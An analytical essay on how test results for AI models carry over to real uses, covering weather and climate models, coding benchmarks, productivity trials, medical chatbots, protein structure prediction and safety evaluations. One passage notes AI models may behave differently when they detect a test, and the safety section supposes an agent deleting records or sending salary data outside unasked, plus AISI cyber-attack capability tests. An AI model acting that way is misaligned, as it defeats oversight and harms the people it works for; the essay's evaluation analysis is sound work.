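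A model can also get each output right and still get the relation between them wrong. *Strategic Governance of AI Models in Earth Science* (Kelp, Arzani and colleagues, 2026), a white paper that has not been peer reviewed, describes a version of the Aurora weather model adapted to air pollution. This version forecasts individual pollutants skilfully up to five days ahead but does not preserve the chemical relationship between nitrogen oxides and ozone. Kelp and colleagues also point out that a model could predict ozone mainly from temperature, because the two usually rise together, and then fail when emissions change or wildfire smoke arrives.

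### Storms stronger than any in the training data

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran a more controlled experiment in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025). A "gray swan" is a physically possible event so rare that the records contain no example of it. Nobody can test a model on storms that have never happened, so the researchers made some real storms new to the model by removing similar ones from its training data.

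Researchers trained 25 copies of the AI weather model FourCastNet, five on each of five versions of the ERA5 weather record for 1979 to 2015. The first version was complete. The second left out every moment when the air pressure anywhere over the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. Stronger storms have lower pressure, so this removed nearly all the Category 3 to 5 cyclones. The third, a control, left out the same amount of data at random but kept the strong storms. The fourth left out strong storms only in the western Pacific, and the fifth only in the North Atlantic.

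All the versions had similar accuracy for global weather. Sun and colleagues then tested them on the 20 Category 5 cyclones of 2018 to 2023, which reached pressures below 970 hPa. The models trained on complete data or on data with random gaps forecast these storms fairly well but underestimated their strength somewhat. Those trained without strong tropical cyclones hardly ever forecast pressures below 980 hPa. When a forecast started with an already strong storm, they predicted that it would weaken. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, they forecast a Category 3 storm instead of a Category 5, and nothing in the output indicated the error.

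This result clearly shows that an overall score can miss a failure in the cases that matter most. Even a test on cyclones might have missed it, because the same models did as well as the others on weak cyclones and on the paths of strong ones. The random-gap control also rules out the explanation that the models failed because they had less data.

The regional versions did much better. Models whose training data lacked only the strong storms of the western Pacific or the North Atlantic still forecast that every storm tested there would intensify. In the western Pacific, they matched the models trained on complete data on 3 of 13 storms. *Tianmu-TC* (2026) reports a similar success for a different cyclone model, trained only on the western North Pacific and tested in six ocean basins. The training data still contained many strong storms from outside the tropics, with pressures just as low,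 but these did not help. They get their energy from temperature contrasts in the atmosphere, while tropical cyclones get theirs from the heat of condensing water.

Experience from one place applied to the other because the same mechanism was at work in both, as in Daniel Steel's comparison of rats and humans. A low pressure reading in both places was not enough. To judge whether a new case resembles the tested ones, an evaluator should therefore ask what produces it before comparing the numbers.

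### Record-breaking weather

Evidence on record-breaking weather at first pointed the same way. Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that physical models forecast it better than AI models did. They counted heat, cold or wind as a record if it was more extreme than anything in the ERA5 data for that place and month from 1979 to 2017 (*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, 2026). *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that the AI model Pangu-Weather forecast typhoon tracks from 2020 to 2024 better than the physical models overall, but did worse than them on rare sudden turns like that of Typhoon Khanun in 2023.

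Later studies of a newer kind of AI model found the opposite for records. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, compared AI models that produce a range of possible forecasts with ECMWF's physical ensemble, which also produces a range. The AI models were better at forecasting extreme heat, including records, in every region and at every forecast length studied. *Beyond the record* (2026) reports that such models also outperform the leading physical systems for most of the variables and forecast lengths it covers, even when conditions exceed local records.

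Wessel and colleagues blame many of the earlier failures on the way researchers compared the models. A model that gives a single forecast and has trained to minimise its squared error learns to give the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that tomorrow reaches 42 °C and a 70 per cent chance that it reaches 36 °C, and the local record is 40 °C. The best single forecast by squared error is

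0.3 × 42 + 0.7 × 36 = 37.8 °C,

so the model misses the record even if it has estimated the chances perfectly. A probabilistic model can report the 30 per cent chance, which is what an official deciding whether to open cooling centres needs to know. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) adjusts for this by converting single forecasts into probabilities before scoring them. On that basis, two single-forecast AI models, GraphCast and FuXi, gave the most informative forecasts of extremes in most settings.

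These results do not contradict the cyclone experiment. A record for one town in one month may be ordinary weather somewhere else, and the model may have learned from similar weather there. In that case, the record is more like a strong storm in a region that had none in the training data than like a storm stronger than any in that data. Still, anyone who had read only the early studies would have been too pessimistic about using AI models for heat warnings.

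Cyclones remain harder to forecast. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested three probabilistic AI models on 178 tropical cyclones. The two in operational use beat the physical ensemble by a wider margin near cyclones than globally, but even after further training on other data, they predicted storm strengths close to those in ERA5, which misrepresents how strong cyclones get. Beucler and colleagues show, for Typhoon Saola in 2023, that a small extra model can correct much of this error. The AI model may therefore be inadequate on its own for warning of a cyclone's winds, but do much better when combined with the extra model.

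AI weather models can also serve purposes other than forecasting. Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, used one to find small changes to the weather before Hurricane Fiona that would have sent the storm towards the US East Coast, as Hurricane Sandy went in 2012. The altered storm's central pressure was more than 20 hPa lower than Sandy's. Emergency planners could use such storms to test their plans, but, as with Katzav's real possibilities, someone must first check that the model is reliable for storms of that kind.

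### A benchmark for 2050

*ClimateBench v2.0* (Watson-Parris, Tobin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a benchmark for physical and AI climate models, although nobody can hold out data from a climate that has not happened yet. The intended use, which it gives first, is to predict how regional temperature and rainfall in 2050 will differ from the averages for 1995 to 2014, given a plausible path for future emissions.

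The indirect tests have three tiers. A model must first be consistent with basic physics, such as the conservation of energy. It must then match observations made since 2015, which its developers must not use in training. Finally, it is tested on climates unlike today's, including the last ice age and a warm period about 127,000 years ago.

The last tier also includes a perfect-model test, in which the tester treats an existing climate model's simulation as though it were the real world. The AI model learns from the earlier part of the simulation and predicts the later part, and the tester can check the predictions at once because the climate model has already simulated that period. This directly tests whether the AI model can extrapolate from a historical record to a warmer climate, but it would miss any error that all the physical models share, because it doesn't check the simulation against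 the real climate.

Watson-Parris and colleagues call the diagnostics necessary proxies for skill in 2050. They regard agreement with the years since 2015 as necessary but not sufficient, because the period is short and natural variability affects it strongly. The held-out years will also lose their value as a test once developers start using them to choose models.

Some AI models have the easier job of emulating a physical climate model, using much less computation. The first version of ClimateBench tested emulators against simulations from the parent model that they had not trained on. This directly tests how well an emulator predicts what the parent would have predicted for another emission scenario. When an emulator is used to predict the climate itself, its predictions include the parent's errors as well as its own.

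Schmidt, Benson and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Machine Learning Emulators Best Support Climate Science?*, apply Parker's adequacy-for-purpose view to emulators. They object that developers tend to choose designs by benchmark rank, assuming that the top model will also be the best one to use. For instance, an emulator with excellent daily averages may be useless for forecasting wind power because daily values can be too coarse. They examined 60 papers that cited ACE2, an earlier version of ACE2.1-ERA5, and found only two that had used it for a concrete practical application.

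### What would play the part of physics?

Scientists can trace a physical model's errors to particular equations and assumptions, but Kelp and colleagues point out that an AI model's internal representations form during training and need not correspond to any physical process. The same is true of language models, whose developers do not write rules of law or medicine for them to follow. The other comparisons with language models below are mostly based on how people build and use the two kinds of model, and no study has tested the two side by side on these points.

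Records of the training data are one of three things that could partly fill the role that equations play in climate models. They can rule out some uses, as when the housing charity rejects a model trained on the old law. They rarely show that a model will succeed, because a model trained on a statute may still misapply it.

Interpretability research could offer more. Researchers look for features inside a network that represent something recognisable, then change them to see whether the output changes as expected. In GraphCast, they found some features that respond to tropical cyclones and others that only encode the model's grid. Kelp and colleagues consider this kind of account closer to the explicit equations of a physical model. For a language model, though, finding a feature that responds to eviction notices would show only that the model detects them, and the charity also needs to know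 what the model does next.

The ordinary software around a model is probably the nearest equivalent today. If the charity's program looks up the current statute and sends every question from Scotland to a person, an engineer can read the code and see why those steps will keep working on unfamiliar questions. NeuralGCM's physical core may do something similar for its learned parts.

A new use of a language model is harder to justify than a new use of a physical climate model, because language models aren't built on known equations. But the two differ less than this suggests, because developers also tune physical climate models, and Watson-Parris and colleagues note that these models increasingly risk fitting today's climate too closely.

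### Sampling instead of waiting

In many uses of AI, direct testing more than makes up for this. The charity can sample its tenants' questions every month and estimate how often the model succeeds without knowing why. Climate scientists can't test their models this way, so the climate comparison makes wider reliance seem harder to justify than it is for uses like the charity's. AI weather forecasting is a better comparison, because forecasters can check its predictions every day.

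The advantage shrinks when failures are rare or slow to appear. If one answer in 1,000 causes a tenant to lose a legal right, a random sample of 300 answers has a 74 per cent chance (0.999³⁰⁰) of containing none. Some uses would also be too dangerous to try out, such as leaving an AI model in sole control of a power grid. For those uses, the evaluator has to argue from other cases, as a climate scientist does.

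### Leaked tests and new versions

Climate modellers tune their models to past warming, and a language model's training data may include the test questions. A good result is less informative in both cases, but climate modellers usually know what they tuned to, whereas a customer often cannot inspect a language model's training data.

The same worry arises for AI models that analyse satellite images. Farajpoor and Narimani (2026), in *Geospatial foundation models and deep learning for climate resilience*, audited 137 studies of hazards such as floods and fires. Although 98 included some test outside the training conditions, the main result came from held-out events in only 31, held-out regions in 25 and held-out sensors in two. They also point out that a region a developer holds out when adapting a model may already have been in the model's earlier, general training data.

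Old benchmark scores are a weaker reason for wider use when the test questions have leaked. But leaks are a smaller problem for someone who can test a model on new questions, like those that arrive in the charity's inbox every week, than for climate scientists, who have only one twentieth century to test their models against.

AI models may also behave differently when they detect a test. Climate models don't have this problem, because their code does the same calculations whether or not anyone plans to grade the results. This difference makes wider reliance on AI models harder to justify, and adding more questions of the same kind doesn't help if the model detects that they are part of a test.

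New model versions cause problems in both fields. The Hamburg group doubled its model's climate sensitivity by correcting programming errors. ACE2 reproduced the warming trend in an earlier experiment, but ACE2.1-ERA5 failed to match the trend in AIMIP. Henn and colleagues think this is probably because the newer version did not receive carbon dioxide as an input. The problem arises more often with language models, since a provider may replace one within months and the customer may not know what changed. An approval for one version then gives only indirect evidence about the next. Repeating a direct test takes fairly little work, so the problem is most serious where the original approval relied on a long chain of indirect evidence.

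### One Earth, many targets

All climate models represent the same planet, and physics connects its parts. If a model handles clouds badly in one region, scientists have some idea where else that will matter. A language model may both answer questions about tenancy law and repair payroll software, and there is no established theory of how success at one bears on success at the other. The cyclone experiment suggests looking for a shared mechanism, but for language models it is usually unclear which tasks share one. In an essay on that experiment, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues also connect it to the general question of whether AI models can cope with cases unlike those they learned from.

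So it is harder to generalize from one use of a language model to another than from one output of a climate model to another, but an evaluator can still judge each use separately.

### When models agree

Agreement between models is weak evidence in both fields when the models share ancestors or data. Landsberg and colleagues compared AIMIP's AI models with five physical ones and found that the AI models agreed with each other much more closely. For monthly land temperatures, the variance between models was 0.73 K² for the AI models and 2.18 K² for the physical ones. They presume this is because all the AI models learned the seasons from ERA5.

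The AI models' range was also slightly too narrow. ERA5's temperatures fell at the edges of that range more often than they should have, while the physical models' range was too wide. Someone who took close agreement as a measure of confidence would have trusted the AI models too much, and that agreement quickly broke down when the sea was warmer.

Language models often learn from overlapping collections of web text, and some learn from the output of others, so their agreement does little to justify a new use. If three models give a tenant the same deadline for challenging an eviction, they may all have learned it from the same out-of-date web page. Disagreement can still warn of errors. If the models give three different deadlines, at least two are wrong, and the charity learns this before paying a lawyer to check.

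## Testing AI systems in the use itself: software, medicine and protein structure

Researchers have tested AI models directly in software, medicine and structural biology, often using models that had already scored well on benchmarks. The models' strong performance carried over to the new use in some cases but hardly at all in others.

The evidence is richest for software, but the studies measure different things: whether an AI model's code passes the tests, whether maintainers find it good enough to keep, whether developers save time, and whether the team ships more products. A benchmark usually measures only the first, while the company with the payroll software cares about the other three.

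### Code that passes the tests

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real bug reports and feature requests that programmers resolved in twelve open-source projects. The model gets the report or request, along with the code as it stood at the time, and writes a change. Tests that the model cannot see then check whether the change fixes the problem and breaks nothing else.

OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having engineers review 1,699 candidate problems and discard the bad ones. In the six months to February 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent, and OpenAI wanted to know whether faulty problems explained the remaining failures. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults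 in 59.4 per cent of them. One test, for example, looks for a function called "get_annotation", but the problem description never mentions that name, so a correct solution that uses another name fails.

That makes 82 faulty problems, or about 16 per cent of the benchmark even if the other 362 are all sound. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs many benchmarks, had estimated 5 to 10 per cent. It now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page about it.

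Faults like these make models look worse than they are, and contamination has the opposite effect. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each recite the original fix for some problems, or details of the problem text. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Nobody knows how large either error is for a given model, so we can't work out their net effect on its score.

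OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the 731 public tasks are broken. The best models' pass rate had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. If 30 per cent of the tasks are broken, a model that failed all of them could score at most 70 per cent, so the best model must have passed at least about a third of them. Some of those passes were probably undeserved. The engineers who reviewed the tasks thought the most common fault was a test that checks too little and lets an incomplete fix through, which affected 9.4 per cent of the benchmark.

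### Code that people would keep

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied whether passing the tests is enough to get code accepted (METR, 2026). Four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 changes by five AI models dating from mid-2024 to the second half of 2025. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before, and accepted only 68 per cent of them. METR therefore divided every acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with a 34 per cent acceptance rate would get an adjusted rate of 50 per cent. Even after this adjustment, the models' acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points below their test scores. METR concluded that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass the tests. Some of the rejected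 changes were only badly written, but others broke other parts of the software or didn't fix the problem.

The three strongest models passed the tests on almost the same number of issues: 60 out of 95 for Claude Opus 4, 61 for GPT-5 and 63 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. But METR found GPT-5's code substantially weaker in quality than the Claude models' code, a difference that a company choosing by test score would have missed.

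OpenAI's engineers asked whether a correct solution could fail the tests, and found many of the tests too strict. METR's maintainers found the tests too lenient. METR also checked 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a change worth accepting. Both findings can be true, because the correct solutions that a strict test would reject may be ones that no model wrote.

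METR gave each model one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer normally revises a change after review. METR also expects that better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. The study is therefore a fairly direct test of accepting a model's first draft, but much weaker evidence about having an engineer send the draft back with comments, which is probably how the payroll company would work.

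### Time saved

Code that needs revision can still save time. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, tested this at METR with 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers decided at random, task by task, whether AI was allowed. When it was, most used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The outcome was

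*S* = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI not allowed) − 1.

The time included any revisions after code review, so fixing bad AI code added to the time recorded for tasks done with AI. *S* was +0.19, meaning that tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent). A negative *S* would have meant that AI saved time.

The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, and after the study they still thought it had cut it by 20 per cent. A company that judges a model by asking its engineers how they got on could therefore be misled. But Becker and colleagues limited the result to its setting. The developers were experts on mature projects that averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards, and they used AI tools from early 2025.

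METR (2026) tried to update the result with a second trial, which began in August 2025 and included 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had taken part in the first trial now took 18 per cent less time with AI (interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more). The 47 new developers took 4 per cent less (interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more).

METR thinks the true savings are probably larger. Between 30 and 50 per cent of the developers said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI. If AI halved the time for three in ten equally long tasks and saved 5 per cent on the rest, the average saving would be 18.5 per cent, but a trial that left out the first group would measure only 5 per cent. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a reanalysis by the blogger TFD (2026),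 fits this explanation. The estimated saving was 6 per cent overall, and 12 per cent on the tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten a lot.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have discouraged people from taking part. Some developers worked on something else while an AI agent was running, so they found it hard to report how long a task took. METR calls its data very weak evidence for the size of the change since early 2025. The 19 per cent slowdown no longer describes current tools, but the trial can't provide a reliable figure to replace it.

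A direct test can therefore go wrong too. The sample of tasks represented the developers' ordinary work at first, but it stopped doing so once they cared which tasks they might have to do without AI.

### What happens in a whole company

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) avoided that problem by using a company's records. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to double their output with AI within a year. The measure of output was merged pull requests, which are proposed changes that the company has accepted into its code. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, when the newest model in use was Claude Opus 4.6.

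The average active developer made 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, an increase by a factor of 2.09. Some of that increase may have had causes other than AI, so He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI, at the April 2026 level of use, multiplied output by 1.46. Developers were not assigned the tools at random, and the estimated average effect of adoption ranges from about 14 to 42 per cent depending on the statistical method.

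Developers did not seem to be gaming the target. The typical pull request got larger, whereas splitting work into small pieces would have made it smaller, and extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain.

For the payroll company, the age of the code may matter more than the average effect. Adopting AI raised output by about 44 per cent in code repositories created since 2022, but by only 12 per cent in older ones, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Newer repositories also used more modern technology, so age may not be the cause. Still, Becker and colleagues found their slowdown in large, mature projects, and payroll software is often old.

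The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. The share that received automated AI review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent.

In METR's study, an accepted change was one that an experienced maintainer had judged worth keeping. By 2026, a merged change at this company might have had no human reviewer, so the company's rising count of merged changes is weaker evidence that the code is good. He and colleagues found no increase in the share of changes that developers later reversed. They treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but the reversal rate could miss hidden defects and code that will be hard to maintain.

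### Products shipped

Writing code faster may also not lead developers to release more software. In a May 2026 working paper, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub between 2022 and 2026. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, so that the comparison group was less likely to be using AI privately. The tools ranged from autocomplete, which suggests code as people type, to agents that work on a task alone.

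| Measure of output | Estimated multiple after adopting all the tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The last row isn't quite comparable with the others because it leaves out agents that work alone. Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity*, notes that the researchers did not calculate an effect on releases for these agents because they cannot release software themselves. The release figure combines a 10 per cent gain from autocomplete with a 20 per cent gain from agents that work alongside the developer (1.10 × 1.20 = 1.32). Commits rose by about 140 per cent with the same two kinds of tool, so the gap between commits and releases is still very large.

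Demirer and colleagues explain the gap with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the stage before with human effort. They estimate that the two are poor substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. A simplified version with one stage and equal weights shows what that implies:

*Y* = (0.5 × *C*⁻³ + 0.5 × *H*⁻³)^(−1/3).

Here *Y* is finished output, *C* is the supply of code and *H* is the human work of reviewing, testing and releasing it. The exponent −3 corresponds to an elasticity of 0.25. If *C* and *H* both start at 1, *Y* is 1. Doubling *C* alone raises *Y* to about 1.21, and an unlimited supply of code would raise it to only 1.26, because people still have to review, test and release the code.

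Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new apps rose on the Apple, Google Play and Chrome stores, but people's total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise on any of the four marketplaces studied. They cannot tell whether the extra apps are poor or people have not found them yet, and their data do not cover software that companies write for internal use.

A team can use a model that scores high on tests, save a modest amount of time and release hardly any more products. These findings don't contradict each other, so it would be a mistake to cite the slow growth in releases as proof that the models can't code, or the rise in commits as proof that they make a business more productive.

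### Medical advice for the public

*Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites a count in which fewer than 6 per cent of generative AI evaluations up to December 2023 considered how people and the system interact.

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports an Oxford-led trial with 1,298 people in the UK. Participants read medical scenarios from a set of ten written by doctors. They had to say what might be wrong and what the person should do, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants used one of three language models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

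When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition about 95 per cent of the time and chose the right course of action about 56 per cent of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 35 per cent of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 45 per cent. They did no better than the control group.

The conversations suggest why. Users often left out important symptoms, and models often mentioned a relevant condition along with others, from which users did not pick it out. If a model mentions the right condition in 70 of 100 conversations and the user keeps it in half of those, the pair succeeds only 35 times. In the trial, neither scores on medical exam questions nor simulations with language models playing the patient predicted how real people would fare. Approving a chatbot for the public therefore requires testing it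 with the public.

GPT-4o did much better in a different use. Korom and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 patient visits at 15 Penda Health clinics in Nairobi. The system read the clinician's notes in the background and showed a warning if it detected a possible mistake. Doctors who later reviewed a sample of the visits found about 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the system than among those without it.

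OpenAI carried out the study with Penda, so it had an interest in the result. The study found no statistically significant difference in how patients said they felt afterwards, and it is unclear whether fewer errors in the notes lead to better health. The contrast with the Oxford trial is still informative, because both used GPT-4o. In Nairobi, a trained clinician took the history and decided which warnings to act on, and nobody had to ask the system a question for it to help.

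Medical training alone doesn't explain the difference. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh et al., 2024), 50 doctors worked through difficult written cases. The median score was 76 per cent for those who could use GPT-4 and 74 per cent for those with only their usual resources, although GPT-4 on its own scored well above both groups. The doctors with GPT-4 had to decide for themselves when and how to consult it. How a clinic fits a model into its work therefore seems to matter as much as the user's expertise, and a good result in Nairobi is only indirect evidence for a hospital that plans to give its doctors a chatbot.

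### From protein folds to mutations and drugs

Proteins are chains of amino acids that mostly fold into particular shapes. Every two years, the CASP assessment asks research groups to predict the shapes of proteins that laboratories have worked out but not yet published, which rules out the commonest form of contamination. A standard CASP score is

GDT = (*P*₁ + *P*₂ + *P*₄ + *P*₈) / 4,

where *P*₁ is the percentage of amino acids that the prediction puts within 1 ångström (a ten-millionth of a millimetre) of their measured position, *P*₂ the percentage within 2 ångströms, and so on. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4 out of 100. Many scientists regard a score of about 90 as comparable with an experiment.

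This success carried over well to predicting the folds of other proteins, and biologists now routinely use AlphaFold's predictions to help interpret their experiments. It carried over because the task was the same as in the test, and the test cases were new to the model. Working out what a mutation does is a different task, which the test didn't cover.

*Using AlphaFold to predict the impact of single mutations on protein stability and function* (Pak et al., 2023) compared AlphaFold's output before and after a mutation with laboratory measurements of how much the mutation destabilised the protein. The change in AlphaFold's confidence was at best very weakly related to the measurements. AlphaFold was trained on the shapes of folded proteins, and a mutation can make a protein unfold more easily without changing its folded shape. DeepMind later adapted AlphaFold into a separate model, AlphaMissense,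 to predict which mutations are likely to be harmful.

Some proteins also switch between two different folds. Chakravarty and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization*, generated more than 280,000 predictions with versions of AlphaFold 2 and 3. They found both folds for 35 per cent of the fold-switching proteins that were probably in the training data. They found both for only one of the seven outside it, despite making about 280,000 more predictions. AlphaFold's confidence scores tended to count against the correct alternative fold, so a user who relied on them would usually have discarded it.

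Microsoft's BioEmu, a newer system that Lewis and colleagues described in *Science* in 2025, does better on a related problem because its developers trained it for that purpose. It generates a range of shapes for each protein, and its training data included simulations of proteins in motion and measurements of stability as well as fixed structures.

Drug designers want to know how a small molecule fits into a protein. AlphaFold 2 could not represent such molecules, but AlphaFold 3 (2024) placed them to within 2 ångströms in about 76 per cent of cases on a standard benchmark. In *Have protein-ligand co-folding methods moved beyond memorisation?*, Škrinjar and colleagues (2025) tested AlphaFold 3 and similar systems on about 2,600 more recent structures. Accuracy fell steadily as the structures became less like those in the training data. This matters in drug discovery because the most valuable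 targets are often unfamiliar.

In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics of protein-ligand interactions*, Masters and colleagues (2025) altered the protein pocket where a molecule binds, replacing the amino acids that hold the molecule in place so that it should no longer bind there. The co-folding models often put it in the pocket anyway. A model that had only memorised the pocket would score as well on an ordinary benchmark as one that had learned why molecules bind.

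The gap may be narrowing. In February 2026, Isomorphic Labs, DeepMind's sister company, said that its newer system had more than doubled AlphaFold 3's accuracy on the least familiar structures in the test by Škrinjar and colleagues. Outsiders can't freely examine the system, so the company's claim needs independent confirmation. Even if the claim is right, knowing where a molecule sits doesn't show whether it will make a safe and useful drug.

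### Would a newer model close the gap?

Many of these studies used models that developers have since replaced, and some of the failures should disappear as models improve. In METR's review, the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was mostly in the quality of the code. In the Oxford trial, the models chose the right course of action only 56 per cent of the time without any user involved, a failure of the models themselves that better ones could correct. Poor accuracy on unfamiliar molecules is also a failure of the models, though correcting it may take new sorts of data as well as a larger model.

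A better model would improve the other Oxford result less. The models already named a relevant condition about 95 per cent of the time, while their users did so less than 35 per cent of the time. If users' success rose in proportion to the model's, a perfect model would raise it to at most about 36 per cent (0.345 / 0.949). The real gain could be larger, because a newer model may be better at asking about missing symptoms and at giving one clear recommendation. But a higher score on the written scenarios wouldn't be evidence of this, since the scenarios already contain all the symptoms.

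Review and release limit the workflow, and faster coding can worsen these bottlenecks, as it did for the reviewers at the company that He and colleagues studied. Companies can respond by handing review to AI too. Demirer and colleagues expect that future tools might either produce code that needs less review or take over more of the later stages. Automating review would remove the bottleneck, but also the person who used to catch the mistakes, so evidence gathered with human reviewers would no longer be direct evidence for the new arrangement.

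The payroll company could find out which kind of problem it has by randomly assigning each upcoming repair to the old or the new model, while keeping the engineers and review procedure the same. If the new model's code passes more tests but the repairs take just as long to reach the live system, the company should look at its review procedure before it pays for a better model.

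## Safety evaluations: evidence for caution and evidence for reassurance

A company that lets an AI agent repair its payroll software also needs to know whether the agent could do harm, such as deleting records or sending salary data to an outside service to finish a job. Safety evaluators distinguish between capability, which is what a model can do if someone pushes it, and propensity, which is what it tends to do in ordinary use. Almost any coding agent can delete a database, so the company mainly needs to know how often an agent does so without being asked.

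*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the same point in general terms, that a system's success at a task reveals little about when the system will attempt it. Whether a model's abilities or its tendencies matter more depends on the danger. A criminal who wants help with an attack already intends harm, so the risk depends largely on what the model can do. When an agent works unsupervised, the risk also depends on the agent's own tendencies.

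The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes current methods as unreliable for measuring either capability or behaviour. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) recommends at least reporting the two separately instead of merging them into one safety score. A weak model that behaves badly and a powerful one that behaves well could receive the same merged score, even though they need very different precautions.

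### Why a failed test proves less than a successful one

Suppose an evaluator asks a model to break into a simulated computer network. If it succeeds, the model has the ability to do this, at least under the conditions of the test. That is a reason to take precautions, even if she doesn't know how often it would succeed elsewhere. If it fails, the model may lack the ability, or she may not have done enough to bring it out.

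Evaluators call this effort elicitation. It includes better prompts, useful tools, extra training and more computing time. Since no test brings out more than the model can do,

measured performance ≤ best achievable performance.

A high score therefore puts a floor under the model's ability, but a low score doesn't put a ceiling on it.

A rough calculation shows what this does to reassurance. Say the evaluator thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a model has some dangerous ability. With strong elicitation, a model that has it would pass her test 95 per cent of the time, and a model that lacks it would never pass. If the model fails, the chance that it has the ability drops to

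0.3 × 0.05 / (0.3 × 0.05 + 0.7) ≈ 2 per cent.

With weak elicitation, a model that has the ability might pass only 40 per cent of the time. A failure then leaves about a 20 per cent chance that the model has the ability. The test report could read "the model failed" whether elicitation was weak or strong.

Anyone who cites a model's failure on a safety evaluation as reassurance also has to give evidence about the elicitation. The reassurance is stronger if several quite different attempts to improve the score made no difference, and weaker if the score was still rising when the evaluator ran out of money.

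Successes can also mislead, because the model may have found the answer key or done something in a simulation that would be useless outside it. But evaluators can usually investigate a success by looking at what the model did, while they have much less to examine after a failure.

### An evaluator that limits its own claim

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models for dangerous capabilities. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with closed models, which people can use only through their developers. Developers can't monitor or withdraw an open-weight model once it is released, so defenders want to know how long open-weight models take to match closed models' new cyberattack abilities.

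AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short cyber tasks, which ranged from tasks for a technically minded beginner to tasks for experts with over ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, an open model from June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. AISI also ran longer simulated attacks. In one, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model nearly seven months older. AISI concluded that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months in cyber capability, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

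AISI gives less weight to the long simulations because it has few of them, and because a model that stalls partway may lack either the hacking skill or the ability to sustain a long plan. It says its set-up probably underestimates the open models slightly, since it made no special effort to draw out their best performance. The real gap may therefore be shorter, and a cautious defender would plan for less than four months. However, the simulated networks have no active defenders, so success in them doesn't show that a model could break into a well-protected company.

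AISI also states that "inferences to other capabilities cannot be drawn". This is a sensible limit, and anyone who wants to know about GLM-5.2's other abilities has to measure them. CAISI, a US government body that tests AI models, did so and found the model's overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, released about six months earlier. That gap falls within AISI's range for cyber, but AISI could not have known this from the cyber tests alone.

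### From biology questions to laboratory work

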